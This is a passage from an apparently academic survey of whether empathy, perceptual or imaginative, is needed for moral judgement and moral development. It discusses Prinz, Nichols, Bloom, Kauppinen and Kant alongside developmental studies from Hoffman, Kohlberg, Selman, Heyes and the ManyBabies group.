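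On these replies, empathy is part of a judgement's history, but Prinz is still right about the judgement itself. In a later survey, *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, Kauppinen (2016) agrees that Prinz's explanation seems better than any theory on which empathy causes every judgement. The counterexamples apply to both perceptual and imaginative empathy, since a person can condemn tax evasion without seeing a victim's face or imagining a victim's situation.

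Empathy might still reveal which acts deserve blame, as when a speaker realises from a friend's face that a remark has hurt her. Prinz accepts this, but points out that she could tell him. Her hurt also doesn't prove that he did wrong, since she may be offended only because her own values are at fault. This objection works against perceptual empathy, which shows that someone is upset but not whether she has good reason to be.

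This objection is less effective against imaginative empathy. Vanderhoek (2016) argues in *The Indispensability of Empathy* that someone who imagines a friend's situation, including the friend's beliefs and expectations, may notice that his own remark was insulting. He then learns what was hurtful about it and can consider whether the friend is right. Vanderhoek accepts that people can make some judgements without empathy and that some moral agents may be incapable of it, but he thinks those who can empathise ought to do so because it helps them judge soundly.

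### Anger, disgust and guilt

Prinz holds that disapproval consists of emotions of blame. He relies on survey research by Paul Rozin and colleagues, who found that people feel anger when someone harms others or violates their rights, disgust when they think an act pollutes the body, and contempt when someone offends against the community, for example by vandalising a park. People feel guilt about their own offences.

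Prinz thinks ordinary punishment can teach a child these responses. If a girl hits another child, her parents may shout at her, send her to her room or take away a treat. She feels frightened, sad or ashamed, and fears losing their love. She also copies their anger and directs it at other children who hit. She comes to feel bad about hitting, even if nobody punishing her mentions the child she hit.

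But parents could teach a child to feel bad about almost anything in this way. If they punish a boy as severely for eating with his left hand as for hitting his sister, he may end up feeling equally guilty about both. Misselhorn objects that Prinz's sentimentalism misses the moral point of view, from which other people matter as much as oneself. The boy illustrates her objection because he has the right feeling about hitting, but it has nothing to do with his sister.

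Prinz could answer that the boy will learn the difference when he finds out what adults in general get angry about. Kauppinen points out that this only moves the question back a generation, because it doesn't explain why adults punish some acts and not others. If earlier adults objected to hitting because they felt for the people who were hit, then empathy or concern shaped the rule, even if the boy learned it through fear.

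Not every philosopher thinks Prinz has settled the separate question of whether each child needs empathy to become moral. *From ape empathy to human morality?* defends the possibility that children do need it for at least some forms of morality. Passos-Ferreira goes further and argues that empathy, whether as shared feeling or as imaginative perspective-taking, is fundamental to developing moral agency.

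As for motivation, Prinz cites research in which empathy led people to help only when helping required little of them. He thinks that guilt, pride and outrage motivate people more reliably. One of his examples is the conservative campaign against gay marriage, which he thinks was motivated by disgust and involved no empathy for the couples. The example supports his claim that people can act on their moral judgements without either kind of empathy. It also illustrates a danger of relying on other emotions instead. A campaigner who acts on disgust may never consider what a ban would mean for the people it affects, and imagining their situation is one way to find out.

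### A concern mechanism and a set of rules

The philosopher Shaun Nichols also thinks that emotions matter, but he doesn't think people need to feel anything each time they judge. As Kauppinen describes it, Nichols's account in *Sentimental Rules* (2004) has two main parts, a body of rules that forbid and permit various acts and a "Concern Mechanism" that responds when a person believes that someone else is in pain or distress. This mechanism can produce concern for the sufferer, the person's own distress, or distress caught from the sufferer.

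Neither part is enough alone. A child is upset when a storm injures someone, but the storm has broken no rule. A rule against wearing odd socks forbids something that upsets nobody. When a rule forbids an act that people would find upsetting even without the rule, Nichols thinks they treat the rule as more than a convention. Psychologists test for this by asking whether the act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children typically say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing the wrong clothes would not.

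Emotions other than concern can have the same effect. Nichols found that some people think it is wrong to spit into a glass before drinking from it, even if the authorities allow it. Nobody suffers in this case, so these people seem to hold to the rule out of disgust rather than empathy.

Nichols's theory is a challenge mainly to imaginative empathy. On this theory, a small child who knows that hitting hurts, and finds this upsetting, does not also need to be able to take the victim's point of view to make moral judgements. The theory does give a role to the simpler responses of contagion and concern, and what it calls contagious distress would count as perceptual empathy in anyone aware that the distress is another's.

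Nichols also explains why some rules outlast others. Rules that fit people's emotional reactions have greater "cultural fitness", meaning that each generation is more likely to pass them on. Kauppinen objects that this explains how moral rules survive but not where they come from. He also thinks the mechanism is too crude, because moral rules distinguish between deliberate and accidental harm, and between harm as a means to an end and harm as a side effect. Distress at someone's pain can't explain why people condemn a torturer who uses a drill but not a dentist.

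Nichols can reply that the rules draw these distinctions and the emotion only gives the rules force. That seems right about how an adult applies a rule, but it doesn't explain why communities adopted rules with these distinctions. Smith offers an explanation, because he argues that the agent's motives determine whether a bystander shares the victim's resentment.

Kauppinen also objects that strangers' distress is less contagious, yet people don't adopt a rule that makes it less bad to hurt strangers for personal gain. This objection is weaker, because a short rule against hurting people may be easier to teach than one with an exception for strangers.

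### Moving a child up the list

Critics argue that empathy makes people unfair, which challenges the idea that people might judge better with empathy even if they can judge without it. In 1995, Daniel Batson and colleagues tested whether empathy leads to unfairness. Participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill girl on a waiting list for treatment that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. The researchers asked some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All of them could then move her into a group that would receive help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim.

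Almost three quarters of the participants who had imagined Sheri's feelings moved her up the waiting list, compared with about a third of those who had tried to stay objective. The participants believed the children who lost their places were as real as Sheri, but only Sheri had been interviewed.

The instruction asked for imagine-other perspective-taking, so the experiment is evidence against a form of imaginative empathy. But it doesn't isolate shared feeling, because Batson defines empathy as an emotional response focused on the other person and in keeping with that person's welfare. Prinz (2013), in *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality*, says "concern" would be a better word for this. If he is right, the result is awkward for his own argument in *Against Empathy*, which uses the waiting list as evidence that empathy is unfair and then recommends concern partly because similarity and closeness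 don't limit it in the same way.

The study is also better evidence about behaviour than about judgement. In a companion experiment, participants assigned tasks to two other people, and some favoured the one they had come to feel for. When asked, these participants agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral, so empathy had changed what they did but apparently not what they thought was right.

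Other evidence of bias involves perceptual empathy more directly. Prinz cites brain scans from 2009 in which white participants responded more strongly to the pain of other white people than to that of Chinese people, while Chinese participants showed the opposite pattern. He also cites research in which mock juries recommended harsher sentences when victims were visibly emotional and lighter ones when defendants showed regret. The jury findings are a serious problem for any theory that starts from signs of feeling, since a victim who keeps calm may have suffered just as much. A juror who wanted to correct for this bias could partly do so by imagining what the calm victim went through.

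### One victim or many

Another objection is that empathy doesn't grow with the number of people suffering. In experiments published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people a chance to donate to a charity. Those who read about one hungry girl gave about twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of hungry people. Researchers call this the identifiable-victim effect. Slovic also reported that people may feel less for two victims than for one.

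The tendency to give more to one named victim than to many unnamed ones now looks much weaker than it did when Prinz was writing. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only about 0.05. In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reported that they had repeated one of the 2007 experiments with about a thousand participants and did not find the effect. Critics of empathy should therefore not rely on the claim that it occurs regularly.

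The underlying worry doesn't depend on this effect. Both kinds of empathy have trouble registering how many people are in need, because a person can see one face or imagine one life at a time, but not a million. Contagion can spread through a whole crowd, but it conveys only the crowd's mood.

### Correcting the response

Hume and Smith knew that empathy is partial, and asked people to correct it by taking up a general point of view or imagining an impartial spectator. Kauppinen develops this into a theory of "ideal-regulated empathy", in which an empathic response counts as moral only after people adjust it towards an ideal perspective. He connects the theory with psychological research on how people regulate their emotions, for example by attending to something else or reinterpreting what they see.

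In his example, a beggar politely asks a man in a fine suit for a coin. The man brushes past, and the beggar mutters "Jerk". An onlooker who empathises with the beggar resents the rich man. When the rich man later explains that he has worked hard for his money and that refusing beggars teaches self-reliance, the onlooker may begin to resent the beggar instead. The onlooker can stop feeling torn by accepting a cocktail from the rich man and forgetting about the beggar, but the beggar will still be angry.

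Kauppinen thinks a different strategy would settle the conflict between people as well as the one in the onlooker's head. The onlooker should consider how the refusal looks to everyone it affects, which will strengthen his response to people unlike himself. He should also set aside his own loyalties and ideals and reinterpret the refusal using expectations that anyone could share, which will weaken his response to his friends. With practice, people may do both without noticing.

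Kauppinen means imaginative empathy, through which people mainly share resentment and gratitude rather than pleasure and pain. He illustrates the difference with two renegade soldiers who kill innocent Afghan families to relieve their own anger. One shoots one family face to face, while the other fires a missile at another from a control room in Miami. The first killer may seem colder, and Slote's theory implies that he had the stronger obligation not to kill. But an observer who imagines being in either family will resent both killers equally, and this regulated response leads to the more plausible verdict.

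Prinz dismisses Hume's version of the idea as "bad psychology". He thinks people rarely take up a general point of view, and that empathy is probably the main obstacle. Against this, Kauppinen cites a study by Eran Halperin and colleagues, in which Israeli participants watched a presentation designed to make them angry with Palestinians. Participants who were told to respond like scientists, in a cold and detached way, reported less anger than the others and more support for conciliatory policies. A second study, about the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership, found a similar effect that lasted five months.

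The studies suggest that people can reduce partisan anger when asked to. But the researchers asked them to be detached, not to empathise with both sides, so the results fit Prinz's view at least as well as Kauppinen's. Kauppinen acknowledges that detachment is not the same as impartial empathy, and that the researchers didn't ask for moral judgements.

A deeper difficulty is that moral judgement seems to depend mostly on the ideal perspective rather than on empathy. If the onlooker already knows that he should give everyone's position equal weight, he might apply that standard directly and ignore his feelings. Kauppinen replies that people don't start with a moral commitment to impartiality. They adopt the shared perspective because they have to get along with each other, and empathy supplies the reactions that they then correct. He also assumes, without arguing for it in the paper, that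 neither reason nor mere understanding requires anyone to care about other people's interests, an assumption a Kantian would reject.

### Rational compassion

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), thinks we should replace empathy rather than correct it. He recommends "rational compassion", which combines care for people's welfare with deliberate reasoning about how to promote it. Suppose a health minister meets a child whom a vaccine has injured. If she shares the parents' anguish, she may want to end the vaccination programme, even though more children would die without it. She cannot meet those children, because nobody yet knows who they would be. A minister with rational compassion would want to prevent as much suffering as possible and would use the figures to decide how.

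Kidder (2021) notes in *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry* that Bloom objects mainly to the experience of simulating another person's emotion, rather than to understanding what that person feels. Bloom's argument therefore applies to perceptual empathy, and to imaginative empathy when it produces a shared feeling. It doesn't count against a minister who imagines the parents' position only to work out what they need.

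Bloom also argues that sharing others' suffering wears people out. Misselhorn objects that he confuses empathy with vicarious distress, which she counts as contagion. Her objection is fair about exhaustion, but it doesn't answer the charge of bias. The minister knows whose anguish she is sharing, and sharing it may still lead her to make the wrong decision.

Compassion might be biased too. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson describes empathic concern as a family of feelings that includes compassion and tenderness. If empathic concern led his participants to favour Sheri, then compassion alone doesn't make people fair, and Bloom's remedy of rational compassion depends on the reasoning. It would then have a good deal in common with Kauppinen's, since both subject a feeling to an impartial check, though they differ over whether the feeling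 has to match someone else's.

Prinz's example of a drug addict suggests that concern does not require empathy, since a friend who cares about her will worry even while she is euphoric. *In Defense of the Moral Significance of Empathy* argues that the two are closer than they seem. Someone in pain usually wants it to stop, and anyone who fully shares her feelings will share that wish, which is a form of concern. This is convincing for pain, and it doesn't require perspective-taking, because an observer can pick up the feeling from her expression. But to cover cases in which people lack concern for their own welfare, the article has to count sharing what they *ought* to feel as empathy, which makes it hard to distinguish empathy from concern.

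Kidder thinks Bloom overlooks what empathy contributes to reasoning. He accepts that bias can reinforce itself, since people empathise most easily with those who already agree with them and then take the shared feeling as evidence that they are right. To counter this, he recommends seeking out unfamiliar experiences and talking with people whose lives are different. The surgeon who pities a contented deaf patient may be compassionate and good at arithmetic, and still count her deafness as a terrible loss in his calculation. If she helped him imagine her life, he could correct that estimate, which he could not do by reasoning further from it.

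### Respect for reasons

Kantians deny that moral judgement depends on any of these kinds of feeling. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man whose own sorrows have left him unable to feel for anyone. He still helps people in need, because he recognises that he ought to. Kant thinks this gives his action a moral worth that it would lack if he had helped only because he enjoyed spreading happiness.

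The man can work out his duty without sharing anyone's feelings. He considers the principle of never helping anyone, and asks whether he could will that everyone followed it. Kant argues that he could not, because he will sometimes need help himself and would then have to want it. He acts on the answer out of respect for the moral law, a feeling that Kant thinks reason itself produces. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett thinks autism supports a view of this kind. Vanderhoek reports her argument that autistic people can be guided correctly by learned principles, without empathy.

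Kauppinen, though a sentimentalist, thinks this view is partly right. He wouldn't want other people to leave his belongings alone only because they thought a theft would upset him. The fact that the belongings are his should be reason enough, even if he wouldn't mind losing them. This is an argument against treating either perceptual or imaginative empathy as the *reason* for respecting someone's rights.

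On this view, both kinds of empathy can still be useful, because someone who accepts a principle of helping people in need must still work out who is in need and what would help. Kant himself, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), wrote that people should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to escape the painful feelings they arouse. He thought nature had given people these feelings to help them do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish.

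## Which kind comes first in moral development

Kant's man who helps without feeling for anyone is an adult who cared about others before his own sorrows numbed him, so his case leaves open how children become moral. Developmental psychologists disagree about whether morality begins with feelings that children pick up from other people or with learning to see things from another person's point of view. Martin Hoffman's *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000) sets out the most detailed theory of the first kind.

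### Five routes to a shared feeling

Hoffman thinks that another person's distress can arouse a child's own in five ways:

- **Mimicry.** The child's face and posture copy the other's, and feedback from her own muscles brings on the feeling, much as Lipps supposed.
- **Conditioning.** An anxious mother holds her baby stiffly, which upsets him. Her tense face and voice occur at the same moment, and later they upset him by themselves.
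- **Direct association.** A boy sees another child bleeding and crying. The sight reminds him of cutting his own finger, and some of that pain comes back.
- **Mediated association.** Someone tells the child in words that a friend's dog has died, and the words call up her own memories of loss.
- **Role-taking.** The child imagines how she would feel in the other's place, or how the other feels.

Mimicry, conditioning and direct association need no language and almost no effort, so they count as perceptual empathy. Role-taking is imaginative empathy. Mediated association falls between them, as in the earlier case of a person who learns from a letter that a friend is miserable. Hoffman thinks imagining oneself in the other's position arouses the stronger feeling but can shift people's attention to their own troubles. A woman who pictures herself in a friend's hospital bed may end up worrying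 about her own health.

The routes can also substitute for each other. If a child can't see her friend's face, the sound of crying or a word from an adult may be enough to arouse her empathy. In Hoffman's theory, role-taking adds to the earlier routes, which continue to work in adults.

### From a newborn's cry to another person's life

According to Hoffman, the main change as children grow is in their idea of other people. A newborn who hears another baby cry starts crying too, without knowing whose distress it is. Towards the end of the first year, babies still respond much as if they were the ones in trouble. Hoffman describes an eleven-month-old girl who saw another child fall and cry. She put her thumb in her mouth and buried her head in her mother's lap, as she did when she was hurt herself.

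Early in their second year, children realise that another child is the one who is hurt, but they offer what they would find comforting themselves. One boy fetched his own mother for a crying friend, although the friend's mother was in the room. Later that year, their help begins to fit the other child's needs. Another boy offered a crying friend his teddy bear, saw that it didn't work, and went next door to get the friend's security blanket.

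During the school years, children discover that other people have a past and a future. They can then be sad for someone who is cheerful at the moment but seriously ill or very poor, and eventually for whole groups of people they have never met.

Once children know that the distress is someone else's, part of their own distress turns into concern for that person. It can also turn into other feelings, depending on whom they hold responsible. A child who thinks a bully made someone cry feels angry on the victim's behalf, and a child who thinks she caused the crying herself feels guilty.

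The blanket story suggests that imaginative empathy is present before age two, if the boy pictured what his friend would want. But he may have seen the blanket stop the crying before. Such observations give rough ages for children's behavior but don't establish the mental process behind it.

### How a reprimand becomes a principle

A girl who has pushed her brother may be upset by his crying but still blame him for getting in her way. Hoffman thinks parents teach her to connect the crying with the push. They can punish or threaten her, which he calls power assertion, or turn cold towards her, which he calls love withdrawal. Or they can use induction, which means telling her what she did: "He's crying because you pushed him and he banged his head."

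For this to work, the parent has to press hard enough to make her stop and listen, but not so hard that she is too frightened to think about her brother. The remark directs her attention to his face, and she comes to feel distress by one of the five routes. She also learns from the remark that she caused his pain, which turns her distress into guilt. She remembers the whole sequence of push, crying, guilt and apology. After enough repetitions, the thought of pushing someone makes her feel a little of the guilt in advance, even with no parent in the room. Hoffman estimated that parents of children between two and ten try to change their child's behaviour every six to nine minutes, so there are many opportunities for repetition.

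A child hears general principles, such as that people should help those in need. These may arouse no feeling in her at first. But if she applies a principle to a case that upsets her, the principle takes on some of that feeling and can later arouse it by itself. Hoffman needs this link between principle and feeling because he accepts that empathy favours friends and people who are present. The link also gives a more definite mechanism for Misselhorn's move from single pangs of empathy to general rules.

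Induction also helps with a problem for Prinz's account, because parents who have to explain what an act did to someone can say a lot about hitting but nothing about eating with the left hand.

The evidence for induction is suggestive. In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared the discipline of seventh-graders in the Detroit area with signs of moral development, such as guilt in stories the children completed. In middle-class families, these signs were stronger where mothers often used induction and weaker where they relied on power. Working-class families showed few such connections. In 1979 Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and Robert King reported, from a study of only 16 children, that toddlers more often made amends if their mothers explained, with feeling, what they had done to someone. In both studies, the child could also have influenced the mother's discipline, since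 it is easier to reason with a child who already minds hurting people.

Even if induction works as Hoffman thinks, it can draw on either kind of empathy. A parent who says "Look, he's crying" relies on the child's perceptual empathy. A parent who says "He spent all morning on that tower" asks the child to imagine what the tower meant to him, and Hoffman expects parents to say more things like this as children get older.

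### Kohlberg's musical chairs

Lawrence Kohlberg, the most influential moral psychologist from the 1960s to the 1980s, studied how people justify their judgements. In his best-known story, Heinz's wife is dying, and the druggist who discovered the only cure charges ten times what it costs to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist won't let him pay the rest later. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should steal the drug.

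Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave into six stages and ignored whether they said yes or no. At stage 1 a child talks about punishment, and at stage 2 about what each person stands to gain. Stage 3 reasons concern what family and friends expect of a good person, and stage 4 reasons concern what keeps society in order. Stage 5 reasons appeal to rights that any fair society would protect, and stage 6 reasons appeal to universal principles.

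At each stage, a person considers more points of view than at the one before. A boy at stage 2 can work out what someone else wants well enough to strike a bargain, and at stage 3 he can consider how a friendship looks from both sides. At stage 6 he would play what Kohlberg called "moral musical chairs", imagining himself in everyone's position in turn and keeping only the claims he could still uphold after changing places. The druggist could not insist on his price if he imagined being the dying woman, but she could still claim her life if she imagined being the druggist. Hare's driver changes places in a similar way, but Hare then adds up the preferences, whereas Kohlberg discards the claims that fail.

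Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues interviewed 58 boys every three or four years for two decades. They reported in 1983 that the boys moved up through the stages in the predicted order and almost never skipped one. Few reached stage 5, and the researchers dropped stage 6 from their scoring manual because hardly anyone's answers fitted it.

Robert Selman, who worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, studied perspective-taking. In his story, Holly has promised her father not to climb trees any more, and then a friend's kitten gets stuck in one. Selman asked children how her father would feel if she climbed up. Children of about four to six tend to say that he will be happy because he likes kittens. They like kittens themselves and don't distinguish his view from their own. From about six, children realise that he may see things differently because he knows different facts. From about eight, they can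 imagine how Holly's reasons would look to him, and from about ten, they can consider both views together as an outsider would. Teenagers can take the standpoint of a whole society.

Selman thought that each level of perspective-taking makes the matching moral stage possible without guaranteeing it. In 1971 he tested 60 children aged eight to ten and found that those who were better at taking perspectives also reasoned at higher moral stages, even after he controlled for verbal intelligence. A year later he retested ten children who had been low on both, and the results fitted his view, though the sample was very small.

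Kohlberg and Selman describe the perspective-taking involved in imaginative empathy, but neither requires the child to share a feeling, so an emotionally cold child could do well on both tests. For these two, "imaginative" in the table means only perspective-taking. The ages are approximate, and Kohlberg didn't tie his stages to fixed ages.

| Age | Hoffman | Kohlberg | Selman |
|---|---|---|---|
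| First year | contagion | not covered | not covered |
| Second year | perceptual, with the first concern | not covered | not covered |
| 3 to 5 | perceptual, with more and more imaginative | neither | neither |
| 6 to 7 | both | neither: fear of punishment | imaginative: others may see an event differently |
| 8 to 11 | both, reaching to another's life as a whole | imaginative, at first for bargains | imaginative: seeing oneself through another's eyes, then both sides together |
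| From 12 | both, for whole groups and joined to principles | imaginative: friends, then society | imaginative: the standpoint of society |

The theories disagree most about young children, and Kohlberg's is weakest there. Some children as young as three or four say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. A child who thought only about punishment would have no reason to say so. Kohlberg's interviews probably show when children can defend a moral judgement in words, which may be years after they can make one.

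### Crawling and walking

Charisi and colleagues claim that imaginative empathy develops only on the basis of perceptual empathy, and that it occurs only in human socialisation and not in other primates. They cite Hoffman's work when they ascribe perceptual empathy to young children, but they don't argue separately that imaginative empathy depends on it. Hoffman's stages can't establish that dependence either, since they show only the order of development.

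Most babies crawl before they walk, but some never crawl and walk perfectly well. To show that walking depended on crawling, one would need to know that babies who are prevented from crawling fail to walk, or at least walk later. The claim about empathy needs evidence of the same kind:

- Nobody acquires imaginative empathy without having had perceptual empathy. One clear exception would refute the word "only".
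- Children with more perceptual empathy early on have more imaginative empathy later, and differences in language or general intelligence don't explain this.
- Strengthening perceptual empathy in some children speeds up their imaginative empathy compared with that of other children.

Showing that one kind of empathy depends on the other also requires ruling out a common cause. To imagine a friend's fear, a child must have been afraid herself and be able to tell her own feelings from his. Perceptual empathy with his fear requires much the same. Both kinds could therefore develop from this experience and ability without either depending on the other.

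Lawrence Walker tested Selman's claim in roughly this way in 1980. He exposed children at Kohlberg's stage 2 to stage 3 reasoning. The children who moved up had already reached the matching levels of perspective-taking and general reasoning. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the children who lacked a supposed prerequisite were exposed to the same reasoning and didn't move up.

Misselhorn's argument for putting perceptual empathy first concerns what perspective-taking presupposes, so it can't take the place of such evidence.

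### Is emotional matching learned?

The belief that babies are born with some form of empathy rests heavily on contagious crying. Marvin Simner reported in 1971 that babies in their first days cry more when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear equally loud white noise. In 1976 Abraham Sagi and Hoffman tested 58 babies about a day old and found that a real cry also made them cry more than a computer-synthesised one.

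The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018), in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, accepts these results but thinks the babies have already learned the response. Newborns cry a lot, and they hear their own cries while they are distressed. The sound and the feeling become linked, so a similar cry from another baby can bring the feeling back.

If her explanation is right, the cries most like a baby's own should be the most effective at making it cry. Simner found that newborns cried more at newborns' cries than at those of older infants, which sound different. It is hard to see why an inborn response to others' distress would be weaker for older infants' cries. Simner also had some evidence that a recording of the baby's own crying had the strongest effect.

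A 1982 study by Martin and Clark found the opposite, with babies crying less at their own cries than at a stranger's. Heyes points out that these babies had produced their own cries only 30 seconds before the test, so the stranger's cries were newer to them. She may be right, but she now explains one result by familiarity and the other by novelty. Her theory could have accommodated either result, so the two together do little to support it. The difference between younger and older infants' cries is the better argument.

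Copying facial expressions is harder to explain by learning, since a baby can't see her own face. If newborns did it, this would suggest an inborn link between seeing an expression and making it. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported such copying in 1977. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues published a much larger study. They tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age with eleven gestures, and found no evidence that the infants imitated any of them.

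Meltzoff and others reanalysed the data and argued that the infants had copied tongue protrusion, but Oostenbroek's group disputed this. A 2021 meta-analysis by Jacqueline Davis and colleagues found a positive average effect across 336 results, but its size varied greatly between research groups. Newborn imitation is therefore poor support for any theory at present, and even a baby who did copy tongue protrusion would not be sharing a feeling.

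According to Heyes, babies learn to match facial expressions because adults imitate *them*. Studies suggest that Western infants spend about 65% of their waking time face to face with a caregiver. Matching expressions occur about once a minute, and the adult does the copying in 79% of cases. So a baby who feels sad often sees a sad face. Later in life, people also see their own feelings on others' faces when they react together to the same event, as when a football crowd winces at a missed goal.

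Heyes also cites experiments in which rats that saw another rat receiving shocks froze only if they had received shocks themselves. In a 1982 experiment by Englis and colleagues, adults went through 16 trials in which another person's distress coincided with something pleasant for them. Afterwards, their faces and bodily responses showed indifference to the other person, or even something like envy or sadism.

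These experiments are good evidence that experience can build and reverse matching responses, but weaker evidence that nothing about the matching is inborn, because people can also unlearn some inborn reactions. Heyes adds that the children of depressed mothers receive less mirroring and are less empathic, but those children also share their mothers' genes and have other difficulties at home. She accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy, but argues that nobody has shown a genetic contribution to the matching itself.

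Much of Hoffman's theory would survive if she were right, because conditioning and direct association are forms of learning. But we could no longer expect every child to have perceptual empathy as a foundation. Children whose carers seldom mirrored them might rarely share a feeling when they see it in someone else, and still learn from conversation what other people go through. They would be exceptions to the claim that imaginative empathy depends on perceptual empathy.

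Heyes's own model allows for this. She distinguishes automatic matching from the slower, controlled processes that interpret it, and says the controlled processes could in principle produce a matching feeling on their own, though she doubts they often do. Adults' facial muscles respond quickly to other people's expressions, for instance, and observed pain affects brain activity after about 140 milliseconds, even when the observers are distracted. But the participants in these experiments had something to see or hear, so the results don't show what happens in a co-worker who grieves for a cheerful colleague. The participants were also adults, in whom the two processes could work together even if they had developed separately.

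The conditioning experiment suggests a direct test of the dependence. If 16 trials can weaken matching in adults, a gentler procedure might strengthen it in young children, and researchers could then see whether those children became better at imagining what others feel.

### Worried babies

Hoffman places the start of concern for others in the second year, because he thinks a child must first understand that she and the other person are separate. In 2013, Maayan Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues argued instead that concern requires only the simple bodily sense of self that a baby has from early on, not the self-knowledge that lets an older child recognise herself in a mirror.

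In a 2011 study, Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler followed 37 babies from 8 to 16 months. When their mothers pretended to have hurt themselves, babies of 8 and 10 months often looked concerned and seemed to be trying to find out what was wrong, for example by looking back and forth between the mother's face and the injury. The babies seldom became very upset themselves, and they rarely tried to help until their second year. In 2021, Davidov and colleagues reported signs of concern from 3 months in a group of 165 infants.

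If babies do feel concern this early, they don't have to pass through a stage of treating all distress as their own. But adults inferred these feelings from the babies' faces, and a wrinkled forehead could mean concern, a milder version of the mother's pain, or perhaps only close attention. The studies do show that babies investigate another's distress at the same age as they begin to react to it emotionally. This makes it less likely that a purely emotional stage comes first and understanding is added later, although looking at a hurt finger isn't the same as imagining the pain.

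### Concern for someone with a neutral face

The clearest sign of imaginative empathy would be a response to someone who shows no feeling. In 2009 Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello reported an experiment with 64 children, aged 18 or 25 months. Each child watched one adult take or destroy something that belonged to another, such as a picture she had drawn. In a comparison condition, the object was something that didn't matter to the victim, such as a blank sheet of paper. The victim kept a neutral face throughout. The children looked at her with more concern when she had lost something of her own, and they were later more willing to help her.

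Since her face showed no emotion for the children to copy, mimicry can't explain their concern. They may have imagined how she felt about her picture. Or, if their own things had once been taken away, seeing it happen to her could have revived the old feeling by direct association. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need a loss that upsets the victim but wouldn't upset the child.

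A 1997 experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik has a somewhat similar design, though it concerns wants rather than distress. An adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out her hand for food. Of the 159 children tested, the 18-month-olds tended to give her broccoli, although they preferred crackers themselves, while the 14-month-olds gave her crackers. In a later re-examination, Ted Ruffman and colleagues cast doubt on whether the younger children's choices showed an understanding of her wishes, or only habit and interest in one of the foods.

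By age three, children also take the cause of a feeling into account. Robert Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello found in 2013 that three-year-olds showed less concern for an adult who cried over something trivial than for one who had a good reason. These children resemble Smith's spectator, who asks what has happened before he shares someone's sorrow.

### What toddlers make of false beliefs

Feelings also depend on what people believe. A girl going home to show a friend her rabbit is happy because she doesn't know that it has escaped. To imagine her happiness, an observer has to set aside his own knowledge that the rabbit is gone. Psychologists test this ability with stories. In one, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. According to Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025), from about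 the age of four children can usually say where Sally will look.

From 2005, several studies without spoken questions seemed to find the ability much earlier. Infants of 15 months looked longer when someone who could not have known that an object had moved searched for it in its new place. Two-year-olds looked in advance at the place where a mistaken person would search. If these results were sound, the most demanding part of imaginative empathy might be available almost as early as perceptual empathy, leaving little time for one to be built on the other.

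Results based on looking in advance have not replicated reliably. Kulke (2018) reports a preregistered attempt to repeat four such tests with the original materials. Only one replicated, and it failed too once the researchers removed confounds. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, tested the same 185 children at two, three and four. On the main combined score, the children's looks did not follow the agent's belief more often than chance at any of these ages.

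ManyBabies, an international group of infant laboratories, then began with a task easier than false belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, asked whether people expect someone who knows where another person is hiding to act differently from someone who doesn't. Participants watched a filmed hiding game while a device tracked their eyes. The 703 adults distinguished between the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not, although toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated where an agent with a simple goal would go. According to the German research funder DFG, the 47 laboratories had collected data from 709 toddlers, so the analysis left out about a quarter of them.

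Toddlers may still be aware of ignorance, since Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the children lacked the understanding or failed to show it in this task. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the group's work as a whole. Larger samples have made it easier to tell whether an effect is real, but a predicted effect may be missing because of the method. Other methods still produce positive results. Zimmer found that 27-month-olds already distinguish a speaker who says "know" from one who says "think".

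*Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports the evidence that comes closest to moral judgement. Toddlers saw two agents open boxes for a character who wanted a particular toy. When the agents had not seen the toys being switched, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box that used to hold the wanted toy, even though it was now the wrong box. They seemed to judge by intention and to allow for the mistake. The result needs replicating, especially since McMillan and colleagues report that 37 laboratories recently failed to find that babies prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones.

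*Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* adds a complication. Nine-month-olds' pupil responses indicated that another agent's view had distorted their memory of where an object was, while 18-month-olds remembered the real location whatever the agent believed. If this is right, young babies may take on another's view without noticing that it differs from their own. This would be like emotional contagion, but with beliefs. It would have little to do with deliberate imagining, just as contagious crying has little to do with sympathy.

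The most defensible order is the gradual one that Poulin-Dubois (2025) describes in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, in which children understand simple desires first and false beliefs last. Imaginative empathy probably develops gradually too, starting with losses a toddler has suffered herself and extending to other people's mistaken beliefs by about age four.

Whether perceptual empathy comes first depends on how it is defined. If it includes contagion, it is present within days of birth and clearly comes first. The definition that matters for morality is stricter and requires some awareness that the feeling is someone else's. Under that definition the order is uncertain, because Hoffman's own account puts perceptual empathy in the second year, within months of the earliest plausible cases of imaginative empathy.

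### What apes know and imagine

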